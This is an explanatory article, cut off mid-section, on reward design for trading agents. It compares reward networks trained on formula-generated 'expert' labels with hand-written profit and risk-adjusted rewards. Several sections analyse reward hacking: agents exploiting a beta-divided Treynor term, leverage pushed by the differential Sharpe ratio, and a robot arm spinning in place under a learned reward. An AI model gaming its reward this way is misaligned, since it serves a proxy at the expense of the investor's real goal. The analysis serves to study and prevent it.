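# Reward models trained on expert labels, compared with hand-written rewards in reinforcement learning for trading

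## Rewards, goals and misspecification in a trading problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by giving it a number after each action and adjusting its behaviour to increase the total over time. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Researchers who apply the method to trading usually write this rule as a formula, such as the day's profit or profit adjusted for risk. The formula is hard to choose because investors differ in how much risk they will bear, and an agent trained on the wrong one learns to trade in ways that don't suit the investor.

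Two papers from 2024 propose learning the reward instead of choosing a formula for it. *R-DDQN* (2024) trains a neural network on "expert" examples to supply the reward, on the ground that hand-designed rewards depend too much on specialists and their differing preferences. *A Self-Rewarding Mechanism in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading Strategy Optimization* (2024) keeps updating such a network while the agent learns, and presents this as a remedy for the limits of fixed rewards. The claim to examine is that a reward learned from experts spares the designer from specifying the goal. The expert examples in both papers give reason to doubt this, because they come from formulas applied to prices, and whoever wrote those formulas specified a goal. Judging whether learning a reward from such examples still gains anything requires some vocabulary.

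### One trading agent

In a simple trading problem, an agent trades a single share once a day. At each step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$, which contains recent prices and its current position. The position is long (it owns the share), flat (it owns nothing) or short (it has sold a borrowed share and profits if it can buy it back for less). The agent picks an action $a_t$ (buy, hold or sell), receives a reward $r_t$, and observes a new state the next day.

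A simple reward is the day's percentage gain on the position. If the share closes at 100 one day and at 101 the next, a long position earns 1%, a short position loses 1% and a flat position earns nothing. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) uses this reward and deducts a cost of 0.2% whenever the agent changes position.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, where the discounted return is

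$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives in a hundred days counts as about 0.37. The expected value of $G$ under a policy is $J(\pi)$, the value of that policy. (Finance uses "return" for something else, the percentage gain on an investment.)

Two further functions break this value down by situation, as *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025) sets out. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ onward. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Q-learning, the family of methods that both 2024 papers build on, estimates $Q$ for the best possible policy and corrects the estimate after every step:

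$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The expression in brackets is today's reward plus the best estimate for tomorrow, minus the agent's earlier estimate. Within it, only $r_t$ carries information about what the designer wants.

### Small traders and fixed prices

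Trading papers commonly assume that the agent is a price taker, meaning that its orders are too small to move prices. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2019) notes that this is not strictly true, because any trade shifts supply and demand and therefore the price, but it ignores the effect because the agent's capital is so small. Papers often also assume that orders of any size are filled at the quoted price (no slippage). *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023) treats the two assumptions separately and ties the price-taker assumption to the depth of the market, roughly how much other traders stand ready to buy and sell near the current price. The price-taker assumption does little harm for a private investor in a large index fund, but it can be badly wrong for a big order in a thinly traded share.

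The consequence is large. Split the state into a market part $m_t$ and a position $p_t$. The action changes the next position, but

$$P(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) = P(m_{t+1} \mid m_t).$$

Prices would have followed the same path whatever the agent did, so a designer with a price history can work out what buying, holding and selling would each have earned on any past day, even if the agent never tried them. *Plan Before You Trade* (2026) uses this independence to plan ahead with a price forecaster that doesn't account for the agent's own trades. A robot's designer can't work out the results of untried actions from a record alone, because a robot's actions change its surroundings.

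It also means that the agent's actions affect its future only through its position. If the state leaves out the position and the reward depends only on state and action, the expected future reward is the same for every action, so the best policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward. *R-DDQN* defines its state by prices and volumes alone, and its network scores each action from that state. Under that definition, future rewards don't affect which action is best.

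### What the investor wants and what the agent gets

The true objective is what the investor wants, which may include growth, a limit on bad months and cash next spring. It is usually not written down in full. A proxy reward is any reward that stands in for the true objective, whether a formula or a network. Finance has standard measures for parts of the objective.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 0.05% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.05. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 0.79. Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall in portfolio value from a peak to a later low. An account that goes from 100 to 120, down to 90 and up to 130 has a maximum drawdown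 of 25%, although it ends with a gain of 30%. *A Self-Rewarding Mechanism in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading Strategy Optimization* reports a Sharpe ratio of 3.94 for its agent on the Dow Jones index, against 1.51 for the best rival, and a drawdown of 5.03%, against 45.57% for one rival.

Such figures depend on the period in which they are measured. A market regime is a period in which returns follow roughly stable statistical patterns. In a calm regime, an index might gain 0.05% a day on average with a standard deviation of 0.7%, and in a crisis it might lose 0.1% a day on average with a standard deviation of 2.5%. If the risk-free rate is zero, the same strategy of holding the index has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 in the calm regime and −0.6 in the crisis.

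Misspecification is a difference between the proxy reward and the true objective that changes which behaviour ranks best. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also define it by ranking, but they include any failure to preserve the true objective's ranking. A difference in the numbers alone is harmless. For example, measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies each one by a hundred but doesn't change the best policy.

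A learned reward that ranks the best outcome correctly can still lead the agent to a bad choice if it misranks the others. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. In trading, suppose the investor would rather be short than flat, and flat than long, while the learned reward ranks long above flat. The error goes unnoticed while the agent can sell short, but if the broker bans short selling, the agent buys when the investor would rather be flat.

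Trading researchers sometimes acknowledge that their reward differs from their goal. *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (2020) calls the Sharpe ratio the core objective of a trading strategy but rewards the agent with daily returns, which it treats as a close relaxation of that objective. *Financial Trading as a Game* (2018), a thesis, maximises expected profit alone and calls this unsatisfying because a less profitable trade with lower variance may be better.

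### When a reward is hackable

In an invented example, an investor is deciding on Monday whether to buy a share priced at 100, and the company reports its results on Tuesday. The share has a 90% chance of gaining 2% by Friday and a 10% chance of losing 6%, so the expected profit from buying is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 6 = +1.2$ percent. But the investor counts each percentage point lost as four, which gives buying a score of $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 24 = -0.6$. Staying out scores zero on both measures, so expected profit favors buying even though the investor prefers to stay out.

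Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this kind of reversal an exact form. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two rewards are hackable if some change of behaviour improves one and worsens the other. For example, let $R_1$ be profit, $R_2$ the investor's score, $\pi$ staying out and $\pi'$ buying. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises profit from 0 to 1.2 but lowers the investor's score from 0 to $-0.6$, so the pair is hackable. Reward hacking occurs when training makes such a change, raising the proxy reward at the expense of the true objective.

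Very few proxy rewards are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may choose any policy, including those that pick actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is easiest to see if the agent may also pick a policy at random at the start and then keep it. Suppose the two rewards never disagree about which of two policies is better, so that one policy is best by both and another is worst by both. Suppose also that the proxy values a third policy the same as picking the best policy 40% of the time and the worst otherwise, while the true objective values it the same as picking the best 60% of the time. An even mix of best and worst would then beat the third policy by the proxy but lose to it by the true objective, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards never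 disagree. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues conclude from this that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and that designers should validate the resulting policy before using it. However, the theorem does not settle whether any particular trading system's reward will be hacked. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a condition that price histories do not meet. It also counts every disagreement between the proxy and true rewards over which of two policies is better, however small the disagreement and even if training would never reach those policies. If the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist. The same paper stresses that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

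*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and asks for a definition with a threshold. In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, the proxy must first correlate with the true objective under some baseline policy. It is hackable if the policy that is best by the proxy, $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$, does worse than the baseline by the true objective:

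$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{baseline}}).$$

An investor can use their current strategy as the baseline. Applying the definition then means checking whether the new agent left them worse off than before.

### Three faults behind one losing trade

In the Monday example, the agent buys at 100 and the share is at 94 on Friday. This loss may not be the result of a fault. Buying was the right decision for an investor who cares only about average profit, even though one such week in ten ends badly. For the investor who counts each loss four times, buying was a mistake, and three different faults could have caused it.

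The designer may have chosen the wrong reward. If the agent trained on profit, it learned correctly that buying earns +1.2 on average, and more data and longer training would only confirm that result.

A reward can also be well designed but badly estimated. A designer might count losses fourfold, compute the labels accordingly and train a reward network on them, but use data from a calm period in which only one comparable week in fifty ended in a fall. The network then learns an average reward of $0.98 \times 2 - 0.02 \times 24 = +1.48$, so the agent buys. Training on data from more volatile years would correct the estimate.

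The last possibility is that the reward is sound but the agent is badly trained. The network correctly gives buying a reward of −0.6. The agent then adds its estimate of the rewards from the following weeks, which should be zero here but is +1 because training stopped too early. The total is +0.4, so buying looks better than staying out. Q-learning is known to overestimate future rewards, and the double deep Q-network, the variant used in both 2024 papers, was designed to reduce this error.

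| Fault | Average reward for buying | Agent's estimate for buying | Investor's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | +1.2 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Right reward, badly estimated | +1.48 | +1.48 | −0.6 |
| Right reward, badly optimised | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

The profit formula and the faulty network are both misspecified because both score buying above staying out, but they need different repairs. Only a learned reward can have the estimation fault, because a formula applied directly to known prices involves no estimation.

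The account balance does not show which of these faults occurred. Learned rewards are usually tested by training an agent on them and watching what it does, but Gleave and colleagues point out that a bad result may come from either the reward or the training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the result depends on incidental choices such as the algorithm and the amount of computation.

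In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained one policy on a learned reward and another on the true reward, then scored both with the learned reward. If the worse policy scores higher, the problem is in the learned reward rather than the optimiser. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward agreed with 96.6% of the preference labels held back for testing, yet the policy trained on it mostly spun the arm in place and succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the spinning policy 45.0 points and the more successful one 3.4.

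High accuracy on test data did not reveal the problem, and a rising success rate may not reveal one either. In the robot experiments in *CriticHack* (2026), the robot could act on the wrong object more and more often during training, even when the learned reward separated successes from failures and task success rose. *CriticHack* proposes checking, before training, how the reward scores the failures that the untrained policy already produces.

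Trading allows a fuller version of the test, because the label formula is known and a price taker's trades can be replayed on the same prices. The test starts by using the reward network to score the agent's trades and a strategy that the investor judges better. If the investor's preferred strategy scores higher, the agent's training failed. If the agent's trades score higher, the next step is to score both with the label formula. The network fits the formula poorly if this reverses the order, and the formula itself is the wrong reward if the order stays the same. The investor has to judge which strategy is better, but the rest of the test needs only code and a price history.

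## Hand-written rewards: profit and risk-adjusted measures

Designers who write a reward by hand usually choose from a small set of formulas, each of which fixes how much extra profit makes up for a given amount of risk. They rarely use a personal weighting like that of the investor in the Monday example, who counted each percentage point lost as four. Some of the formulas also produce the expert labels in the 2024 papers, so a fault in a formula can also affect the reward network.

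### Profit and growth

The plainest reward is the change in equity, the amount by which the account's value rises or falls in one step. In 1998, Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, wrote it out for an agent that always trades the same number of shares. With one share at price $z_t$, a position $F_t$ of 1 (long), 0 (flat) or −1 (short), and cash that earns no interest, the reward is

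$$R_t = F_{t-1}(z_t - z_{t-1}) - \delta\,|F_t - F_{t-1}|,$$

where $\delta$ is the cost of changing the position by one share. These rewards add up to total profit, so an agent that maximises them acts like a trader who is indifferent to risk. For such a trader, a sure gain of 1 is worth the same as an even chance of gaining 12 or losing 10.

When a trader reinvests, percentage returns compound, so their sum does not measure total growth. Log returns, $\ln(W_t/W_{t-1})$ for wealth $W$, can be added. Without discounting, they sum to $\ln(W_T/W_0)$, the log of total growth. Suppose an agent can stake its whole account on a coin toss that adds 50% or takes away 40%. The average gain is 5%, so an agent rewarded with percentage profit would take the bet. But one win and one loss turn 100 into 90, and the average log return is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 1.5 + \ln 0.6) = -0.053$, so an agent rewarded with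 log returns would decline it.

The log return rewards only long-run growth. Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, warn that an agent rewarded only for return can end up almost permanently invested when it trades a rising share index. Holding the index may well be the best way to earn this reward, so the behaviour needn't be a training failure. An investor who can't tolerate the falls along the way needs a different reward formula.

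### Charging for variance

A mean-variance reward subtracts a charge for unsteady results:

$$r_t = R_t - \lambda (R_t - \bar{R})^2 .$$

Here $R_t$ is the percentage return, $\bar{R}$ is its average, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the risk penalty. The penalty applies to returns both above and below the average. With an average of 1% a month and $\lambda = 3$, a month of +11% scores 0.08 instead of 0.11, and a month of −9% scores −0.12 instead of −0.09. Some designers square the whole return and use $R_t - \kappa R_t^2$, which needs no estimate of the average. Under both formulas, the reward reaches a maximum and then falls as the return rises further. The second formula peaks at $R_t = 1/(2\kappa)$.

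The Sharpe ratio is harder to turn into a reward, because it describes a whole record of returns and an agent needs a number after every step. Moody and Saffell's answer is the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return changes a running estimate of the ratio. The estimate rests on two exponential moving averages, $A$ for returns and $B$ for squared returns:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t^2 - B_{t-1}).$$

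The small number $\eta$ sets the weight of the newest return. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so the running Sharpe ratio, leaving out the risk-free rate, is

$$S_t = \frac{A_t}{\sqrt{B_t - A_t^2}} .$$

If $\eta$ were zero, the new return would have no weight and $S_t$ would equal $S_{t-1}$. The reward is the rate at which $S_t$ moves away from that value as $\eta$ rises from zero. Hold the old averages $A = A_{t-1}$ and $B = B_{t-1}$ constant, and write $\Delta A = R_t - A$ and $\Delta B = R_t^2 - B$ for the rates at which the two averages change. The quotient rule then gives the result that Nawathe, Panguluri and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, derive:

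$$D_t = \frac{\Delta A}{(B-A^2)^{1/2}} - \frac{A\,(\Delta B - 2A\,\Delta A)}{2\,(B-A^2)^{3/2}} = \frac{B\,\Delta A - \tfrac{1}{2}A\,\Delta B}{(B-A^2)^{3/2}} .$$

Added up and multiplied by $\eta$, these rewards approximate the change in the Sharpe ratio over the whole period.

Differentiating $D_t$ by the latest return shows which returns the formula favours:

$$\frac{dD_t}{dR_t} = \frac{B - A R_t}{(B-A^2)^{3/2}} .$$

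If the average return $A$ is positive, the reward rises with the return up to $B/A$ and falls after it. For a record with a monthly mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 4%, $B = 0.01^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.0017$ and $B/A = 0.17$, so the reward is highest for a monthly gain of 17%.

| Return in the month | Profit reward | Log-return reward | Differential Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | −0.10 | −0.105 | −3.57 |
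| 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| +10% | 0.10 | 0.095 | 1.74 |
| +17% | 0.17 | 0.157 | 2.13 |
| +34% | 0.34 | 0.293 | −0.13 |
| +44% | 0.44 | 0.365 | −3.57 |

A monthly gain of 44% scores the same as a loss of 10%. Gains that large are rare in a diversified portfolio, so the ceiling, above which larger gains score lower, may never matter there. A trader who invests in small companies or uses borrowed money can reach it. The ceiling also falls as the mean return rises, and with a mean of 3% and the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring month is a gain of 8.3%.

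The formula closely resembles the mean-variance reward. Apart from a constant and a positive scaling factor, $D_t$ equals $R_t - \kappa R_t^2$ with $\kappa = A/(2B)$. The designer no longer chooses the risk penalty $\kappa$, because it is calculated from the agent's past returns. When those returns average below zero, $A$ and $\kappa$ are negative, and variance raises the reward because it brings a negative ratio closer to zero. With a mean of −1% and a standard deviation of 4%, for example, a loss of 44% scores the same as a gain of 10%. The agent also needs $A$ and $B$ in its state, because otherwise identical trades in identical markets earn different rewards for reasons it can't observe.

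Moody and Saffell tested the differential Sharpe ratio as a reward on a choice between the S&P 500 index and Treasury bills, retraining each year on the previous twenty years. Over 1970–1994 their main system had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding the index. Later results from Nawathe and colleagues are less encouraging. They trained nine pairs of agents on large US shares, with one agent in each pair rewarded for profit and the other by the differential Sharpe ratio. In seven pairs the profit-trained agent had the higher Sharpe ratio in 2018–2019, even though the other agent's reward matches that measure more closely. The researchers conclude that the differential ratio is harder to learn from.

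### Losses, drawdowns and weighted sums

Few investors mind a surprise gain, so some rewards charge only for losses. Downside deviation replaces each positive return with zero before averaging the squares:

$$\sigma_{\text{down}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0, -R_t)^2}.$$

Subtracting the average squared loss from the average return penalizes large losses disproportionately without limiting the reward for gains. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) considers only the worst outcomes, such as the average result in the worst 5% of months. A reward based on CVaR suits an investor who can tolerate frequent small losses but wants to avoid ruin.

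Measures of this kind are estimated from few observations, since the worst 5% of a hundred monthly returns is only five returns. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculates how many years of data are needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. If the event has a 5% chance of happening in any year, estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes $0.05 \times 0.95 / 0.01^2 = 475$ years of data. Assuming that returns are normally distributed reduces the data needed, but Lo points out that real returns, especially those of hedge funds, have many more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

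Drawdown penalties express a preference about the path of the account's value. They can apply to the level of drawdown or only to increases in it. If an account falls from a peak of 120 to 90 and then climbs back through 100 and 110, its drawdown goes from 25% to 17% to 8%. A penalty on the level applies at all three points, even while the account recovers. Duong and Huynh penalize only increases, so the agent is penalized once, for the 25% drawdown. They also raise the penalty when the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, is high. In their test on an S&P 500 fund in 2020–2022, an agent with a fixed penalty on the level kept its maximum drawdown to 9.5% but earned just 5.9% over the three years.

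Their full reward is a weighted sum of log return and penalties for drawdown, turnover and departure from a target position. The target comes from a table that prescribes full investment in a calm rising market and an 80% short position in a crisis, so the designer has written part of the trading strategy into the reward.

Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, argue that a reward built on a single measure invites reward hacking, and they combine four:

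$$\mathcal{R} = w_1 R_{\text{ann}} - w_2 \sigma_{\text{down}} + w_3 \frac{\mu_p - \mu_b}{\beta_p} + w_4 \frac{R_{\text{ann}} - R_f}{\beta_p}.$$

$R_{\text{ann}}$ is the annualised return, $R_f$ is the risk-free rate, and $\mu_p$ and $\mu_b$ are the average returns of the portfolio and a benchmark. Beta, $\beta_p$, measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 1 tends to rise and fall by the same percentage as the market. The last term is the Treynor ratio, which is the return above the risk-free rate per unit of beta. A designer can set the four weights to express different preferences, from pure growth to beating an index.

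Dividing by beta creates a new way to hack the reward. Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta stays above roughly 0.3 to show that the reward is bounded, but their agent can take long, short or neutral positions, and a mix of long and short positions can have a beta close to zero. A portfolio that beats the risk-free rate by 10% with a beta of 1 has a Treynor ratio of 0.1, while one that beats it by 2% with a beta of 0.01 has a ratio of 2. With enough weight on the Treynor term, an agent would do best to cancel out almost all of its market exposure and keep a small profit. If beta turns slightly negative, the same profit produces a large penalty.

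Someone also has to choose the weights. Srivastava and colleagues train one agent for each combination of weights on a grid and compare the agents' risk and return on past data, but a person must still decide which balance of risk and return suits the investor. Their tests don't show whether the four terms help, because they compare the agent with other trading strategies on a commercial platform, not with the same agent trained on a simpler reward.

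### How a strategy games the Sharpe ratio

Investors rank funds by the Sharpe ratio, and a short-term version of it serves as an expert label, but unusually large gains can lower the ratio. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, imagined an analyst who knows in advance which companies in an industry will do better than the others in the coming year. The analyst buys the better half and sells the worse half short, and so never has a losing year. On US data for 1981–1999, this strategy would have earned an average of about 64% a year in a typical industry. Yet in some industries its Sharpe ratio was hardly above 2.5, because some years were so much better than others. If the analyst threw away every gain above that of the worst year, all years would be the same and the ratio would be infinite.

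Nobody can throw gains away at a profit, but a fund can sell them. An option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price (a call) or to sell it at a fixed price (a put), and the seller collects a premium. A fund that sells calls gives up its largest gains in return for premiums. One that sells puts collects premiums in most months and pays out heavily in a crash. Goetzmann and colleagues derive the best possible combination. If outcome $i$ has true probability $p_i$ and market prices imply a probability $\hat{p}_i$, the return above the risk-free rate that maximises the Sharpe ratio is

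$$x_i = \bar{x} + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{\hat{p}_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average and $\gamma$ a positive constant. The ratio $\hat{p}_i/p_i$ can't fall below zero, so no outcome pays more than $\bar{x} + \gamma$. It can rise without limit in a crash, when investors will have paid far more than the odds justify for protection, and the loss rises with it. The strategy needs no skill at picking investments.

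An invented fund gains 1% in most months and has a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. Its expected return is $0.98 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 60 = -0.22$ percent a month. But the chance of 24 months without a loss is $0.98^{24} = 0.62$, so about 62% of two-year records show only steady gains. With random variation added at a standard deviation of 0.5% a month, such a record has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 7, although the true ratio is slightly negative. Value at risk, a common measure of the loss that a fund exceeds only 5% of the time, also leaves out the crash, because it happens in just 2% of months. CVaR, the average return in the worst 5% of months, is −23.4% when calculated from the true odds, but it also leaves out the crash when calculated from a record without one.

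Lo invented a larger version called Capital Decimation Partners, which simply sells put options. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, it would have turned \$100 million into \$2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999 without a single losing year, while the S&P 500 would have turned the same sum into \$367 million. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a newspaper account of a real fund, Integral Investment Management in Dallas, which boasted the highest Sharpe ratio in the hedge fund industry in 1998 and appears to have sold puts on US share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly \$43 million in it.

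An agent that only buys and sells one share can't write options, but it can still game the ratio by changing the size of its bets. Goetzmann and colleagues find that the best strategy over time borrows more after poor results. The differential Sharpe ratio pushes an agent the same way. Suppose next month's return on a normal-sized position has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The multiple of that position with the highest expected reward for the month is

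$$k = \frac{B}{A}\cdot\frac{m}{m^2 + s^2}.$$

With $m = 1\%$, $s = 4\%$ and a past record that matches these values, $k$ is 1. If a run of poor returns halves the average $A$ to 0.5% and leaves $B$ unchanged, $k$ rises to 2. The agent should then double its position, even though the outlook for the market hasn't changed.

*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll, Spiegel, Goetzmann and Welch, 2007) reports that gaming can substantially affect popular performance measures even when transaction costs are high.

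### A measure that resists gaming

The same article proposes a measure that an uninformed trader can't expect to improve by such means. For $T$ periods, each $\Delta t$ years long, it is

$$\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+R_t}{1+R_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right),$$

where $R_{f,t}$ is the risk-free rate for the period and $\rho$ is the investor's risk aversion. $\Theta$ can be read as the yearly return above the risk-free rate that, if it were certain, would satisfy the investor equally well. As $\rho$ approaches 1, it becomes the average log return above the risk-free rate, so the log reward is a special case.

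Two features of the measure prevent the tricks described above. Larger gains always raise the score, so selling them cheaply doesn't help. The sum also has a separate term for each period, so past results don't change which bet is best now. This second feature makes the measure easy to use in reinforcement learning. Each step's reward is $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ times the term in square brackets raised to the power $1-\rho$, and maximising the expected undiscounted sum of these rewards reflects the same preference.

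The choice of $\rho$ strongly affects how much a large loss counts. Under a plain profit reward, 60 monthly gains of 1% make up for one loss of 60%. Under the log return it takes 92, and at $\rho = 3$ it takes 266. The invented fund averages 49 gains for every loss, so its expected reward, calculated from the true odds, is negative under all three.

Ingersoll and Welch establish the result only for an investor whose attitude to a given percentage loss doesn't depend on their wealth. The designer must also choose a value of $\rho$ that fits the market. Suppose an index beats cash by 5% a year with a standard deviation of 16%. An investor with $\rho$ of about 2 would want to put all their money in the index without borrowing. If the designer sets $\rho$ to 1 instead, an agent with no skill can raise its expected score by borrowing to hold nearly twice as much of the index.

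The measure also can't reflect a crash that hasn't happened yet. The invented fund's true score at $\rho = 3$, with a risk-free rate of zero, is about −49% a year, but a two-year record without a loss scores about +12%, whatever the value of $\rho$. A score that doesn't change with $\rho$ is itself a warning sign. In an article on Hungarian funds, Rácz discusses a "doubt ratio", which is used to detect manipulation by calculating the risk aversion that a record implies. An agent trained on calm years has no such check, and it will learn to collect the 1% even with a better formula.

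### A step-by-step reward and a mandate for the final date

Many investors state their goal for a date, such as the value of a pension fund at the end of a mandate, while the agent's reward arrives step by step. Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far this translation can lead an agent astray. Their mandate is to maximise

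$$E[X_T] - \varphi\,\mathrm{Var}(X_T),$$

the expected final wealth minus a charge for its variance. The obvious reward applies the same formula to each step's gain. It goes wrong because variances don't simply add up. For two steps with gains $Y_1$ and $Y_2$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_1 + Y_2) = \mathrm{Var}(Y_1) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2).$$

Suppose today's gain is +2 or −2 with equal odds, and tomorrow's is +1 or −1, so their variances are 4 and 1. If the two gains always have the same sign, the total is +3 or −3 and its variance is 9. If they always have opposite signs, the total is +1 or −1 and its variance is 1. A reward that penalizes each day's variance separately uses a total of 5 in both cases, so the agent doesn't learn that a position today can add to, or hedge, the risk of later positions.

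Other errors in translating a mandate into a reward are smaller. Squaring the whole return, as in $R_t - \kappa R_t^2$, also penalizes the expected part of the gain. A designer can correct this exactly when returns are independent over time. For a single asset with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, multiplying the mandate's $\varphi$ by $s^2/(m^2+s^2)$ removes the extra penalty, provided that each gain is first converted to its value at the final date. Tavakoli and colleagues prove that, without this conversion, no constant $\kappa$ reproduces the mandated policy when cash earns interest, because the best trade under the reward then depends on the size of the account, while the best trade under the mandate does not.

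Under a mean-variance mandate, a plan that is best at the start may stop being best halfway through, even if nothing unexpected happens. Tavakoli and colleagues therefore aim for an equilibrium policy, in which the agent can't improve the mandate's score by changing any single action, given what it will do afterwards. They judge an agent by its distance from this policy and by the most it could gain by changing one action.

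Their simulated market switches between two regimes that the agent can observe. Expected returns depend on the current regime and the next one, so today's gain helps predict later gains. They created nine markets by combining three probabilities of staying in the same regime with horizons of 4, 12 and 24 steps. In each market, they trained neural networks from twenty random starting points, or seeds. One version used the step-by-step reward, and another added an estimate of the missing covariance term, learned from samples. Both versions had the same data, network sizes and starting weights.

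Adding the covariance term and refining the network that estimates future gains cut the average distance from the equilibrium policy by 59.2%, from 0.610 to 0.249. The gain still available from changing one action fell by 81.4%. The refinement contributed very little to the drop in distance, since the covariance term alone reduced it to 0.251.

A separate experiment varied the amount of data, using tables instead of neural networks. With 128 samples for each combination of time and regime, both rewards did about equally badly, with distances of 1.50 for the step-by-step reward and 1.44 for the corrected one. With 8,192 samples, the distances fell to 0.59 and 0.16. More data reduced the estimation error for both rewards but could not make up for the term missing from the step-by-step reward, an omission that a designer would hardly have noticed with few samples.

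Tavakoli and colleagues then repeated the comparison in two of the markets, with ten seeds each, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. The correction reduced the distance by 33.3%, from 1.73 to 1.15, and the available gain by 49.8%. The corrected agent was still far from the mandate, so training caused much of the problem here.

The paper also gives a way to check an agent without knowing the equilibrium policy. The check combines separate errors in the agent's choices, the reward and the estimate of future gains into an upper bound on the gain from changing any single action. For one agent, it used 786,432 fresh observations, as many as there are in about 3,100 years of daily prices, and gave a bound of 0.0050, ten times the true figure of 0.0005. An investor who tolerates at most 0.001 would have found the result inconclusive, even though the agent was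 good enough. The observations must also be independent of one another, which successive days in a real market are not.

Tavakoli and colleagues ran their historical test on a simpler problem, choosing a portfolio one month at a time. They used US industry portfolios (10, 30 or 49 industries) over the 432 months from January 1990 to December 2025, with seven ways of estimating how the industries' returns vary together. In all 21 combinations, a reward with both its risk and cost terms correctly scaled led to almost exactly the portfolio given by the investor's formula. The uncorrected squared-return reward missed that portfolio by a small but measurable amount.

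The faithful reward did worse than the uncorrected one in every combination when scored by the mean and variance of the returns actually achieved, so anyone choosing between them by backtest would have picked the less faithful one. With ten industries, the Sharpe ratios were 0.570 for the portfolio given by the formula and 0.573 for the uncorrected reward. A portfolio that ignored expected returns and simply minimised variance reached 0.645, and an equal split between industries reached 0.622. This is probably because the formula relied on average returns from the previous ten years, which are a poor guide to the next month, and the uncorrected reward reduced the influence of those estimates by penalising risk more heavily.

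## What the expert labels are

No person labels the training examples in the *R-DDQN* experiments. The examples come from "pre-designed rules", and the paper acknowledges in its discussion that a specific formula labels the data. It nevertheless presents its alternative to hand-written rewards as a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which chatbot developers use to train language models on people's ratings.

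*A Self-Rewarding Mechanism in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading Strategy Optimization* attributes "trader intuition" to its expert rewards. Its training algorithm gets these rewards from a function that returns a number for each action, using formulas that contain only prices, the trader's position and a few constants.

### Formulas, judgements and demonstrations

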